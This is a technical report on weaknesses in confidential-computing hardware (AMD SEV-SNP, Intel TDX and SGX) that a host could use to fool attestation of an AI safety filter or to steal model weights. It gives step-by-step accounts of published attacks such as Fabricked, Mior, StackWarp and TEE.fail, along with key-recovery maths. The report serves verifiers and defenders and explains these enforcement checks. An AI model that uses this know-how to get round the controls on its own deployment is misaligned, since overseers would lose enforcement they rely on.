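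Reading counters after each instruction requires single-stepping, which Intel TDX tries to detect by checking whether the host interrupts a virtual machine suspiciously soon after it resumes. In TDXdown (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth bypassed this check by changing the processor's speed so that TDX misjudged how much time had passed. When TDX does detect stepping, it runs a few more instructions before returning control to the host. The researchers found that the host could count these instructions, and they used the counts to recover a signing key from wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Intel corrected the timing check in a TDX update, but developers have to prevent leaks through instruction counting themselves, by writing code that executes the same number of instructions whatever the secret is.

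Other teams have used the hardware's power meter. An AMD notice describes one such attack, PowerHooK, which makes the virtual machine repeat the same stretch of code speculatively, so that small differences in power use add up, and recovers bytes of an encryption key. SEV-SNP lets a customer require that the power meter be off. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers attacks that use the controls a host has for dividing cache space and memory bandwidth among its customers.

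AMD says that nearly all of these techniques are outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for finding such leaks, recommends constant-time code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is hard to apply to a whole virtual machine, because most of its software was written for a trusted operating system. It is more practical for enforcement code, because only a few routines handle the keys that enforcement depends on. However, CipherLeaks shows that constant-time code can still leak secrets.

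### Which stolen secrets break enforcement

Gloria Z points out that a TEE can't offer privacy without integrity, because altered code could simply send the data elsewhere. Integrity, however, can sometimes survive a loss of privacy. Asad and colleagues write that under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine that reads its own private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. An attack that only leaks data doesn't break this guarantee, so the filter's code and threshold stay unchanged. Some attacks do more than leak data. With StackWarp, for example, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues changed how a protected virtual machine executes. To defeat the filter with a leak alone, a host has to steal something it can use elsewhere.

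An attacker with an attestation key can forge a report that makes a machine with neither a filter nor a TEE pass attestation, and so obtain the key to the model weights. Foreshadow and SGAxe both extracted attestation keys.

A host that steals a connection key can impersonate a real machine through the relay attack on attested TLS. CounterSEVeillance and TDXdown both recovered signing keys, the kind a server uses to prove its identity in TLS. Making a new key for each connection helps because the host would have to steal it during the handshake, and few clients would wait the eight minutes that takes. A faster leak would remove that protection.

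Attesting after the handshake also stops an attacker who has only the certificate key, but not one who steals the connection's shared secrets during the session. The host carries the encrypted traffic, so with those secrets it could decrypt a user's request and send back its own correctly encrypted answer.

A host that has the key to the model weights can run the model elsewhere without a filter. Coverage then fails, even though every report from the attested machine is still true. SKYFALL recovered a disk-encryption key, which is worrying because encrypted weights normally rely on the same sort of key.

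A slow leak is enough to steal a key. An attack that recovers one byte a second would take more than 3,000 years to copy 100 gigabytes of weights, but only 32 seconds to copy a 256-bit key. Deleting the key after loading the model gives the host less time to steal it, but the host can restart the virtual machine and ask for the key again. A developer should therefore treat an unusual number of restarts as a warning.

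User data is the least useful secret to a host that wants to avoid the rule. If the host reads a conversation from memory, the user loses their privacy, but the filter has still checked the request. This would be a complete failure for WhatsApp's Private Processing, though a regulator concerned only with the filter could still rely on the attestation report.

A regulator's test prompts are an exception. They are also user data, and a host that could read them would learn what inspectors look for. If an auditor's secret questions leaked from the TEE in Schnabl and colleagues' system, the signed score would still be authentic but would no longer be good evidence about the model. If a private classifier leaked, the host could likewise practice evading it.

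| Stolen secret | Does enforcement fail? | How far the damage spreads | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Yes | Any number of invented machines, for every verifier who accepts the key | Verifiers reject the key |
| Connection key | Yes, for the connections it protects | One server or one session | A new key, once the leak is fixed |
| Key to the model weights | Yes, if the weights are secret | Every copy of the model the host makes | Nothing, for that version of the model |
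| User data | Usually not | The people whose requests leaked | Nothing, for data already taken |

A verifier can use this to judge a newly published leak. Whether the attacker can reach one of the first three secrets on a machine with current updates matters more than the leak's size or severity score.

### Whether a leak can reach AMD's signing key

A leak that affects Intel's enclaves can expose the attestation key directly, but AMD signs reports on a separate core, the security processor. ServerNews' *Ядра RISC-V пропишутся в чипах AMD Zen 6* reports that AMD has traditionally used a small 32-bit Arm core as the security processor, and that Linux code suggests the coming Zen 6 generation will use a RISC-V core instead.

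SKYFALL reads data left in the L1 cache of a main core. The attestation key stays inside the security processor, so it should never be in that cache. SKYFALL did reach microcode and System Management Mode memory, which are among the best-protected data on the main cores, but neither contains the attestation key. CipherLeaks and CounterSEVeillance extracted keys belonging to the virtual machine's own software. Keeping the attestation key in the security processor is an advantage of AMD's design over Intel's against leaks.

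Attackers have also broken into the security processor by other means, including flaws in its firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack in which researchers ran their own code on the processor, which required physical access to the machine. AMD considered the attack outside SEV-SNP's guarantees but released a fix in December 2025.

A separate core also doesn't hide how long it takes to answer. In TPM-Fail (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered signing keys by timing signatures from the main cores. The keys belonged to Intel's version of a TPM, a security component that signs statements about a computer's state. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 timing leak in shared TPM code that could let a privileged attacker falsify a TPM's attestation keys. None of these attacks recovered the SEV-SNP signing key, which is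 a different key, but the security processor's signing code has to be constant-time for the same reason.

A leak on the main cores could also do serious damage without exposing the signing key. When a virtual machine requests an attestation report, the host carries the request to the security processor. AMD's specification has the virtual machine encrypt the request so that the host can't change it. The encryption key is in the virtual machine's memory, and a host that read this key could write its own request and choose what goes in the report's 64 bytes of free space, such as the fingerprint of a key on an unfiltered machine.

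The security processor would then sign a genuine report with the approved measurement and the wrong fingerprint. If the developer encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key whose fingerprint is in the report, the host could decrypt it. This attack is more limited than stealing the attestation key, because the host needs a real AMD server running the approved image and can't claim any other measurement. But the developer's five checks would all pass, and so would a check that the report matches the connection.

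## Firmware and processor flaws that make a genuine report false

A host that can change what the chip measures or executes has an easier job than one that steals secrets from a protected virtual machine, which must find the right secret and then use it elsewhere. It can run a filter that approves everything and get a signed report describing the real one, or launch the real filter and take control of it afterwards. Researchers have done both on AMD processors using only software.

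### Firmware that the host may replace

An AMD server's motherboard stores the security processor's firmware, which AMD writes and signs, and the boot firmware (usually called UEFI or BIOS), which the motherboard's maker supplies. SEV-SNP's guarantee depends on the security processor's firmware and on the microcode, which AMD also signs.

The guarantee isn't supposed to depend on the boot firmware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains that AMD treats this code as untrusted and that nothing in SEV-SNP verifies it. In the running example, SEV-SNP should keep the host out of the virtual machine even if the host installs boot firmware that it wrote.

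Some motherboards contain a chip that accepts only boot firmware signed by the manufacturer. The chip helps an honest host keep intruders out, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the host. Large cloud companies often have custom motherboards, which may lack the chip, and the attestation report can't show whether it is present because SEV-SNP doesn't communicate with it.

Before SEV-SNP starts, the boot firmware configures part of the processor's internal routing. AMD leaves this to the firmware because only the motherboard's maker knows how the devices are connected, and it has the security processor check the result. If the check misses something, the untrusted firmware can undermine SEV-SNP's protection.

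### How Fabricked leaves memory unguarded

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries requests to read and write memory. The processor also communicates with devices, such as USB controllers, by reading and writing special addresses, so the network routes some requests to the memory chips and others to devices. The security processor sets the routing rules for memory before the main cores start, and the boot firmware sets separate rules for devices.

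SEV-SNP keeps its table of who owns each block of memory in ordinary memory, where the hypervisor could normally change it. To prevent this, some of the table's entries block the hypervisor from writing to the table's own memory. The security processor fills in these entries when SEV-SNP starts, and until then the hypervisor can write there freely.

The attack, called Fabricked, prevents those entries from ever reaching the table:

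1. The host installs altered boot firmware. Normal boot firmware asks the security processor to lock the device rules and then tells it that startup is complete. The altered version does neither.
2. The hypervisor fills the memory reserved for the table with values of its own choice.
3. The hypervisor changes a device rule so that it covers the table's addresses, and asks the security processor to start SEV-SNP.
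4. The security processor writes the table's secure starting values. The network applies the device rules first, sends the values to a place where no device answers, and discards them.
5. The security processor reports success. The hypervisor puts the old device rule back, and can now rewrite the table whenever it likes.

The fourth step contradicts AMD's documentation, under which requests for memory should follow the memory rules. The researchers found the real behavior by experiment. They first redirected reads meant for a USB controller, and the reads returned all ones, as usually happens when no device responds. Next they applied a device rule to ordinary memory. The main cores still got the right data, but the hardware that checks a network card's access to memory did not. Finally they tried the security processor and found that the whole table still contained zeros after SEV-SNP had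 started.

AMD had anticipated attacks of this kind. The security processor's firmware, whose source code is published, builds a map of memory and confirms that the table doesn't overlap any device's addresses. This check doesn't help if the routing rules are unlocked, because the host can then change the routes. The firmware never checked that the rules were locked.

Schlüter and colleagues ran the attack on a 16-core AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, with an ASRock motherboard that accepts custom boot firmware. They did not have a suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They also avoided testing on rented cloud servers because providers restrict firmware changes and a faulty image could have disabled the machine. The attack probably isn't specific to their test machine, since AMD issued fixes for all three generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric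 to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

### A false measurement and a hidden debug mode

The security processor keeps a page of memory for each virtual machine that contains the machine's launch measurement and settings. It encrypts this page, but only the table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. Schlüter and colleagues exploited this in two ways, each of which makes a different premise false.

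To falsify the measurement, they launched an approved image and saved the part of its page that holds the 48-byte measurement. They then launched an altered image and confirmed that its attestation report gave a different measurement. Every time they wrote the saved value into the altered image's page, the next report contained the approved measurement.

In the running example, the host would launch the approved filter once to save its measurement and then run a version that allows every request. All five of the developer's checks would pass, and the developer would send the model weights' key to a machine with no working filter.

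The researchers describe this as forging attestation, but the attestation key never leaves the chip. Key secrecy still holds, while honest measurement fails.

In the second test, the virtual machine started with the approved image and its report was true. Schlüter and colleagues then turned on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor use the security processor to decrypt or change any part of the machine's memory. They couldn't edit the debug setting directly because the page containing it was encrypted. But a changed 16-byte block of ciphertext decrypts to essentially random data, so the debug bit has an even chance of being on. The attacker tries new values until a debug command succeeds.

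Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the attack should take two attempts on average. Over 1,006 runs, it took an average of 1.97 attempts, and the average time was 1.59 milliseconds. The slowest run needed 21 attempts. The virtual machine can't detect failed attempts.

A host could use this to weaken the filter after the developer has finished checking it, by overwriting the threshold, or to read the key to the weights. The developer's check that debug mode is off would have passed, because it was off at the time. A later report might reveal the change, since scrambling the block also corrupts the settings next to the debug bit. But the host carries every request for a report to the security processor, so it could presumably restore the original ciphertext first.

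Google Project Zero, a team that looks for serious software flaws, had proposed the debug-mode trick in an earlier review of SEV-SNP. The page has no integrity check of its own, so only the table protected it from being overwritten. Such a check could have stopped the scrambling even after the table failed.

Schlüter and colleagues traced Fabricked to the missing check on the lock and the order in which the network applies its rules. They recommend that the security processor check that the lock is set, or set it itself, and then rebuild its map of memory. They also recommend that the network apply the memory rules first when routing the security processor's requests, though they could not tell whether that would require a new chip. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published an advisory in April 2026 listing it as CVE-2025-54510.

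### Mior and other attacks on the same table

In November 2026, after Fabricked was fixed, another ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers disclosed Mior, a new attack on SEV-SNP's startup. Like Fabricked, it corrupts the ownership table by misrouting the security processor's requests. *Mior* (2026) describes sending the requests to a device that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked made them disappear.

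The team used a graphics card for this. According to The Hacker News, they believe the security processor reads values back to check that they arrived, so the check would have failed if the writes had disappeared. The card stored the values in its own memory and returned them when they were read back, so startup finished without errors. Part of the real table remained uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

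From there, the team could do what Fabricked did. They turned on debug mode in a virtual machine that had it disabled, and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless image. In the running example, the host would need an extra device in the server, which it could easily add. (The developer's list of acceptable GPUs wouldn't help, since the card never has to run the model.)

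The researchers regard Mior as unrelated to Fabricked and its fix, so a server with that fix still needs one for Mior. The attack also works with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. The team tested one processor, again an EPYC 9135, and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD lists corrected firmware for the security processor dated August 12, 2026, but it planned to give server makers the full firmware package only in December.

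The table was already a target before either attack. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a catch-22 in AMD's design. The table's own entries protect it, so something else has to protect it while the first entries are being written. AMD gave that job to the security processor. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* explains that a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations, let the main cores control parts of the table before the security processor had finished.

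The copy of a value in the memory chips may be older than the one in a core's cache, and hardware normally ensures that every component reads the latest. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could configure a bridge between the security processor and the main cores so that the security processor no longer had access to the contents of the cores' caches. The hypervisor could then read and write memory inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

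These attacks suggest that the weak point is the boundary between the security processor and the rest of the chip. If the host controls where the security processor's reads and writes go, the processor's firmware can run as AMD intended and still produce a false result.

### Microcode that AMD didn't write

AMD distributes microcode updates to fix bugs, and a processor should accept an update only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025, Google's security team disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in the microcode loader that let a host make processors accept updates AMD had not signed.

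Each update carries a public key along with its signature. To save space, the processor stores only a short fingerprint of AMD's key and compares it with a fingerprint of the key in the update. This is safe if nobody can find a second key with the same fingerprint, which a proper hash function would ensure.

AMD had used a different tool, called CMAC, which calculates a short code from some data and a secret key. CMAC works through the data in blocks, and the main step looks like this:

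new value = E(K, old value XOR next block)

Here E is encryption with the key K, and XOR combines two strings bit by bit. The construction is secure as long as K is secret. Anyone who knows K can run the step backward by decrypting, and so can calculate a block that produces whatever final value they want. The processors all used the same key, an example printed in a US government standard.

The Google team could therefore generate public keys that matched AMD's fingerprint until they found one whose private key they could work out. They signed their own microcode with that private key. In their demonstration, the microcode made the processor's random-number instruction always return four.

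That alone could make keys guessable, but microcode can also change the effect of other instructions. In the running example, the filter's code would be intact and its measurement correct, but the instruction that compares the classifier's score with the threshold could return the wrong result. The operating system, the enforcement code and any program checking them all run on the same cores, so none of their results can be trusted.

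An attacker needs administrator access to the server from outside the virtual machine, and the host already has that access. The security processor doesn't run this microcode, so the flaw doesn't directly expose the attestation key. The flaw mainly damages run-time isolation. Every field in the report can still be true except the microcode version, which may no longer identify the microcode the cores are running.

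AMD fixed the flaw with microcode that uses a stronger check. On some machines, it also updated the security processor's firmware so that verifiers could confirm the fix through attestation. Strong signatures still matter because attacks such as SKYFALL expose AMD's decrypted microcode, which could help people write their own microcode.

### Taking over a virtual machine after an honest launch

In two attacks from the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute, the chip launches the approved code and reports it accurately, but the host then makes that code misbehave by disturbing the processor it runs on. Neither attack alters the measurement or the microcode.

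The first was CacheWarp, which CISPA disclosed in 2023. The processor instruction INVD empties the cache without first saving its contents to memory. A host could abuse this instruction against AMD's protected virtual machines, according to Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News. If a program changes a value and the host discards the change before it reaches memory, the program later reads the old value. CacheWarp therefore broke memory freshness, AMD's guarantee that data read from memory is the latest value written there.

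A filter could be easy to defeat this way. Suppose its code sets a variable to "acceptable" at the start of each check and changes it to "blocked" if the classifier flags the request. A host that discarded the second write would let the request through. Code that starts from "blocked" would resist this version of the attack, though a host might find another value to roll back. CISPA used CacheWarp to hijack programs, break into protected virtual machines and gain administrator rights inside them.

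StackWarp, which Zhang and colleagues disclosed in January 2026, uses a different part of the processor. A running program keeps temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, along with return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a subroutine ends. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack, and AMD's cores have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer.

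The researchers found an undocumented control bit that a hypervisor can use to interfere with this circuit. According to The Hacker News, an attacker running code on the same core through hyperthreading can use the bit to shift the stack pointer inside the protected virtual machine. The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker doesn't need to read the machine's memory.

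Researchers used StackWarp to bypass the password checks of OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to servers, and sudo, which gives a user administrator rights. They also ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. This would completely defeat a safety filter, because code in the kernel can change the filter's threshold, skip the classifier or send the key to the weights elsewhere. A smaller error might be enough if it made the program return to a point after the line that blocks a request.

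They also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. The classic way to do this relies on a shortcut in how servers calculate RSA signatures. The public number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and the server calculates the signature separately for each prime before combining the results. If an attacker disrupts only the half for q, the faulty signature s reveals the other prime:

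p = gcd(sᵉ − m, n)

Here m is the signed value, e is part of the public key and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Dividing n by p gives q, and the attacker can calculate the private key from the two primes. A host could use a key stolen this way for the relay attack on attested TLS.

StackWarp, listed as CVE-2025-29943, affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025. Zhang also advises turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with a special need for integrity protection. The host normally controls this setting, but SEV-SNP's launch policy lets a virtual machine's owner forbid hyperthreading, so a developer doesn't have to trust the host to turn it off.

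Attesting more often would not reveal either attack, and a request for a new report might pass through software that the host has already taken over.

### What AMD's severity ratings leave out

AMD rates StackWarp as medium severity, at 4.6 out of 10. CacheWarp scored 6.5, RMPocalypse 6.0, and the microcode signature flaw 7.2, which counts as high severity. The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little.

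Most of these flaws are moderate problems for an ordinary company running its own servers. The scoring system gives a lower score to attacks that require high privileges, and an intruder who has already taken over the hypervisor doesn't need StackWarp to harm ordinary virtual machines. Similarly, according to the Mior paper, its attack adds nothing against a virtual machine that already trusts its host.

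The severity ratings are a poor guide when the host is the suspected attacker, because it already has those privileges. For the verifier in the running example, a medium-severity flaw that changes what the filter does is worse than a high-severity flaw that crashes the server.

AMD has fixed or announced fixes for all the flaws described here, but there are likely more to fix. Kovacs reported that AMD's August 2026 updates also dealt with a flaw in SEV-SNP that let an attacker run arbitrary code.

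### Whether repeated discovery is a bad sign

Defenders of TEEs argue that a steady supply of published flaws shows that researchers are doing their job. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* argues that a product gets stronger as more people examine it. Schlüter and colleagues, who have done much to break SEV-SNP, end their paper by encouraging AMD to publish more of its code.

AMD published parts of the security processor's firmware in August 2023 (Dohrmann 2024, *All Your Secrets Belong To Us*), which helped the Fabricked team considerably. They used the source to find where the debug setting sits in a virtual machine's page and to check which defenses AMD had already tried. A secretive attacker with enough time might have worked this out from the compiled firmware, leaving AMD unaware that it had something to fix.

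The flaws are also specific mistakes that can be repaired. Fabricked exploited a missing check, and EntrySign exploited a badly chosen hash function. Neither is evidence that chips are inherently unable to protect a virtual machine from its host. Chip designers could also reduce the risk by not letting the host choose the boot firmware. Public documents for Arm's forthcoming equivalent indicate that every program in its boot sequence will be signed, though the Fabricked team had no hardware to test this on.

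The argument is weaker for the ownership table. Researchers disclosed RMPocalypse in October 2025, Fabricked in April 2026 and Mior in November 2026, and all three corrupted this table during startup. If each repair had made the startup process sound, the next team should have had to find a different target. Mior needs an extra device, which suggests some progress, but the result for the verifier was the same.

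This record supports only limited confidence in an attestation report. AMD fixes the flaws that researchers disclose, and a patched server is harder to attack than an unpatched one. But a verifier who fully trusted a report in early 2025 was wrong to do so, because there were several flaws that nobody had yet published. Unpublished flaws probably remain, especially at a boundary that three successive teams have broken.

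### Intel TDX and the flaws that nobody can look for

On Intel TDX, the TDX module manages the protected virtual machines. It is a program that Intel signs and that runs on the main cores. Outside experts have examined it several times with Intel's help.

Google Project Zero (2023) and colleagues from Google Cloud reviewed version 1.0 of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) before Intel shipped it, and found ten confirmed vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, the team considered 81 possible lines of attack. The most serious flaw, which Intel scored at 9.3 out of 10, was in the handling of interrupts. Intel fixed nine of the ten in the code and addressed the last by changing its guide for boot firmware developers, which works only if they follow it.

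Later reviews examined version 1.5 of the TDX module, which supports live migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine from one server to another without stopping it. The first server has to export the machine's whole state, and the second has to import it. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft found three flaws that let an attacker break TDX's central guarantee, either by falsifying attestation data or by taking over the module completely.

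Hania and Netzer's *Compromising confidential VMs and then fixing it* describes an attack on migration. A small helper virtual machine negotiates the encryption keys for the move. A host working with a dishonest helper could get the keys, decrypt the exported machine, alter it, re-encrypt it and import the result. The customer couldn't tell the altered machine from a fresh one. Refusing migration was not a reliable defense, because the import step didn't check whether the machine was allowed to migrate. Intel added that check and changed the attestation report to also reflect the helper's side of the move.

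In the running example, the host could have launched the approved filter, then changed its threshold while moving it to another of its own servers.

Google's security team spent five months of 2025 working with Intel on version 1.5. The Hacker News' *Over 60 Software Vendors Issue Security Fixes* (2026) reports that they found five vulnerabilities and nearly three dozen smaller weaknesses and possible improvements. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, was again in migration. SecurityWeek explains that the module checked a virtual machine's settings before using them, and a host could switch on debug mode in between. The host could then access the machine's entire decrypted state, much as it could after Fabricked.

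Intel (2026) rated the resulting advisory high severity and released fixes in February. Google's team observed that the new features had made a highly privileged program more complex. That is a reason to expect more flaws, and Intel has continued to announce them. In August, Intel issued another high-severity advisory for the module, which included an authentication fault. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed together.

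These reviews cover the module much better than what happens before it starts. TDX also treats the boot firmware as untrusted, and relies on signed Intel programs and code resembling microcode to check that the firmware has configured the machine safely. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test whether something like Fabricked would work on Intel's processors, but gave up because the checking code is closed and they could find no documentation of how Intel routes memory requests. In their 2023 review, Google's reviewers considered malicious boot firmware and found no weakness, but said they lacked the specification and source code to judge properly.

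Nobody has published a Fabricked for TDX, but how much this should reassure a verifier depends on how likely researchers were to find one. If d is the chance that a search would have found the flaw if it existed, then after an unsuccessful search:

P(flaw) = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

Suppose, for illustration, that two products each have a 50% chance of containing such a flaw. Researchers would find the flaw, if present, 80% of the time in the first product, whose code they can read, but only 10% of the time in the second, whose code they can't. If both searches find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17% for the first product but only to about 47% for the second.

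In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a related flaw in which some Xeon 6 processors mishandled overlaps between protected memory ranges when using TDX, and released new microcode. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to control System Management Mode. The boot firmware installs this mode, so a host could gain control of it by replacing that firmware. A verifier therefore shouldn't prefer TDX to SEV-SNP just because researchers have published fewer attacks on how TDX starts.

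## Physical access to memory and the forged reports it allows

AMD and Intel have responded to most firmware flaws with new firmware and microcode. But no update can change the circuits that encrypt a server's memory, and since 2024 researchers have repeatedly got around that encryption with equipment costing between $10 and $1,000. The attacker has to open the server and either alter a memory module or attach hardware to it. This would be difficult for a remote criminal, but the host in the running example owns the server and could do it during routine maintenance.

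### What server memory encryption leaves out

Data in memory chips outside the processor needs three kinds of protection from someone with physical access to the connecting wires. Secrecy means an observer can't learn the data from the traffic. Integrity means the processor detects if anyone has changed the data or moved it to another address. Memory freshness means the processor reads the latest value written to an address.

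An old value can pass every check except one for freshness. Suppose the developer lowers the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 so that it blocks more requests. If the host saved the encrypted 0.9 and puts it back, a processor that doesn't check freshness reads a valid number at the right address, encrypted with the right key, and the filter returns to the looser setting.

The first version of Intel SGX provided all three protections. It kept a version number for each 64-byte block of data, along with a check value that would expose any tampering. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a proposal for a new memory design, gives the encryption step as:

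ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES(address, version number)

AES is a standard cipher, used here with a secret key. The version number changed with every write, so the ciphertext changed even if the data didn't. But the version numbers were also in outside memory, where an attacker could restore an old number along with the old data. SGX therefore protected them with a layer of counters, protected that layer with another, and so on up to a top layer inside the processor, where the attacker couldn't reach it.

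This tree of counters scaled poorly to large servers. Each extra layer multiplies the protected memory by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues, which would have taken four more layers. Fetching the counters from memory slows programs down, and storing the tree leaves less memory for them.

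Intel dropped the tree, and its server processors use a simpler encryption method with no version numbers. Johnson and colleagues stated that, against an attacker with physical access, the new design protects neither integrity nor freshness, and it protects secrecy only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once. It still keeps out the host's software, because the processor checks each access to protected memory. Firmware also checks at startup that no two protected addresses lead to the same memory cell, since software could otherwise use one address to bypass the other's protection.

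TDX can run in two modes (Intel, 2026). The default, logical integrity, relies on the processor's access checks. The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check value of fewer than 30 bits to each 64-byte block. This uses space that normally holds error-correction data, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. The check value depends on the ciphertext, the address and the key, but not on a version number, so an old block still matches its old check value.

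| Protection against physical attack | Original SGX | TDX, default mode | TDX, stricter mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

### Recognizing values without decrypting them

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a method that cryptographers designed for disks. It works on 16 bytes at a time:

ciphertext = AES(K, plaintext XOR t) XOR t

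Here K is the key and t is a number that the processor calculates from the address. Because t differs between addresses, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But t is fixed for each address, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that a given value written to the same address produces the same ciphertext every time until the key changes.

Suppose the classifier writes its verdict to the same 16 bytes after every request. An observer on the wires sees one ciphertext most of the time and a second one occasionally. If the observer sends a request that the classifier is sure to block, the second ciphertext appears, and from then on the observer can read every verdict without decrypting anything.

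Intel calls this building a dictionary, and notes that each 64-byte block has four dictionaries. Programmers can make a dictionary less useful by mixing random data into the value, but Intel warns that doing this just once only makes the dictionary larger. Software has to change the random data on every write, which takes extra memory, so this defense suits a few routines that handle keys better than a whole virtual machine.

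The CipherLeaks attack on AMD processors exploited the same weakness from the hypervisor. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it doesn't stop an attacker who physically taps the memory bus.

### How TEE.fail recovered Intel's certification key

Tapping those wires was once considered too expensive to be a worry. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost at around $170,000. In 2025 they tapped the wires for under $1,000, with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and secondhand equipment. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and connected it to an outdated logic analyzer, which records electrical signals. Their attack, TEE.fail, was the first of its kind on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

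The equipment could record only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before it will turn on SGX or TDX. The researchers had to make the secret pass through the channel they were watching:

1. They worked out which addresses belong to which module, and changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the watched one.
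2. They kept emptying the processor's caches, so that the enclave had to fetch its data from memory.
3. They used the host's control over the machine to pause the enclave at chosen moments, so that they could match the recording to the steps of its calculation.

The attack targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the Intel program that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Each signature it makes uses a secret number, k, which must never leak. To save time, the signing code fills a small table with precalculated values, then works through k a few bits at a time, using each piece to choose an entry from the table.

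The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation. They recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries as the code filled it. When the code later used an entry, they identified it by its ciphertext, which gave them the next few bits of k. If the code handled four bits at a time, for example, 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number.

The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every security update a verifier could require, so a developer who accepted only the newest firmware and microcode would still have accepted it.

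### From one secret number to the private key

Intel's certification key makes signatures with a common method called ECDSA. The secret number k is its signing nonce, which is unrelated to the random number a verifier sends to check that a report is recent. The signer uses a new k for each signature and calculates:

s = (z + r d) / k mod n

The private key is d, z is a hash of the message, and r and s together make up the signature. The number n is public, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Dividing by k here means multiplying by the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

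Anyone with the message and its signature knows z, r, s and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, so the signature alone doesn't give away the key. Someone who learns k can rearrange the equation:

d = (s k − z) / r mod n

For example, with the small numbers n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, r = 11 and z = 3, the signer calculates z + r d = 3 + 77 = 80, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. Dividing by k = 5 is the same as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 11 × 14 = 154, which leaves a remainder of 16, so s = 16.

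An attacker who has learned that k = 5 calculates s k − z = 80 − 3 = 77. Dividing by r gives 77 / 11 = 7, which is the private key.

The example uses an arbitrary r, but a real signer derives r from the nonce k. An attacker who recovers k can therefore check it by deriving r and comparing the result with the r in the signature. Real values of n are also 78 digits long, so nobody can find k by trying every possibility. But if the nonce leaks from even one signature, the attacker can compute the key, no matter how many signatures it has made safely before.

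With Intel's certification key, Chuang and colleagues certified attestation keys that they had made themselves, outside any Intel enclave. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for any software on any computer. This makes the key secrecy premise false, and a host would need to open only one server to do it. (The researchers also passed NVIDIA's checks, by adding a GPU report borrowed from another computer.)

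Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs inside SGX to keep their data private, shares one master key among all its machines. The researchers recovered a private key from the network's enclave on one machine and used it to obtain the master key. They did not use Intel's keys, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented the attack. A host could try to recover the key to the model weights in a similar way.

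TEE.fail did not recover AMD's attestation key, which stays in the security processor. It did extract signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential virtual machine, by recording a Zen 5 server's memory traffic. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's code was constant-time and the processor had Ciphertext Hiding. The host can't forge an AMD report with these stolen keys, but they may be enough for a relay attack.

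### DDRop and the write that never arrives

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down so that old equipment could keep up, which might have revealed the attacker. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack in September 2026 that changes the contents of memory running at full speed. The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development, and someone can install one in minutes.

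DDRop causes memory to discard selected writes. The interposer introduces an error into the processor's write command. A DDR5 module checks each command, discards any faulty one and sends an alert to the processor. The interposer blocks the alert, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data remains in memory and still decrypts correctly, so without freshness protection the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

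The researchers used this to take control of TDX's page tables. The TDX module keeps these tables encrypted so that the host can't change them, but the attack goes around the module:

1. The host launches a virtual machine of its own and leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory.
2. The host has the TDX module add that page to the virtual machine's page tables. The module fills the page with empty entries.
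3. The interposer drops those writes, so the chosen data stays there, and the processor treats it as page-table entries.
4. The false entries let the host's virtual machine reach any physical address in the server.

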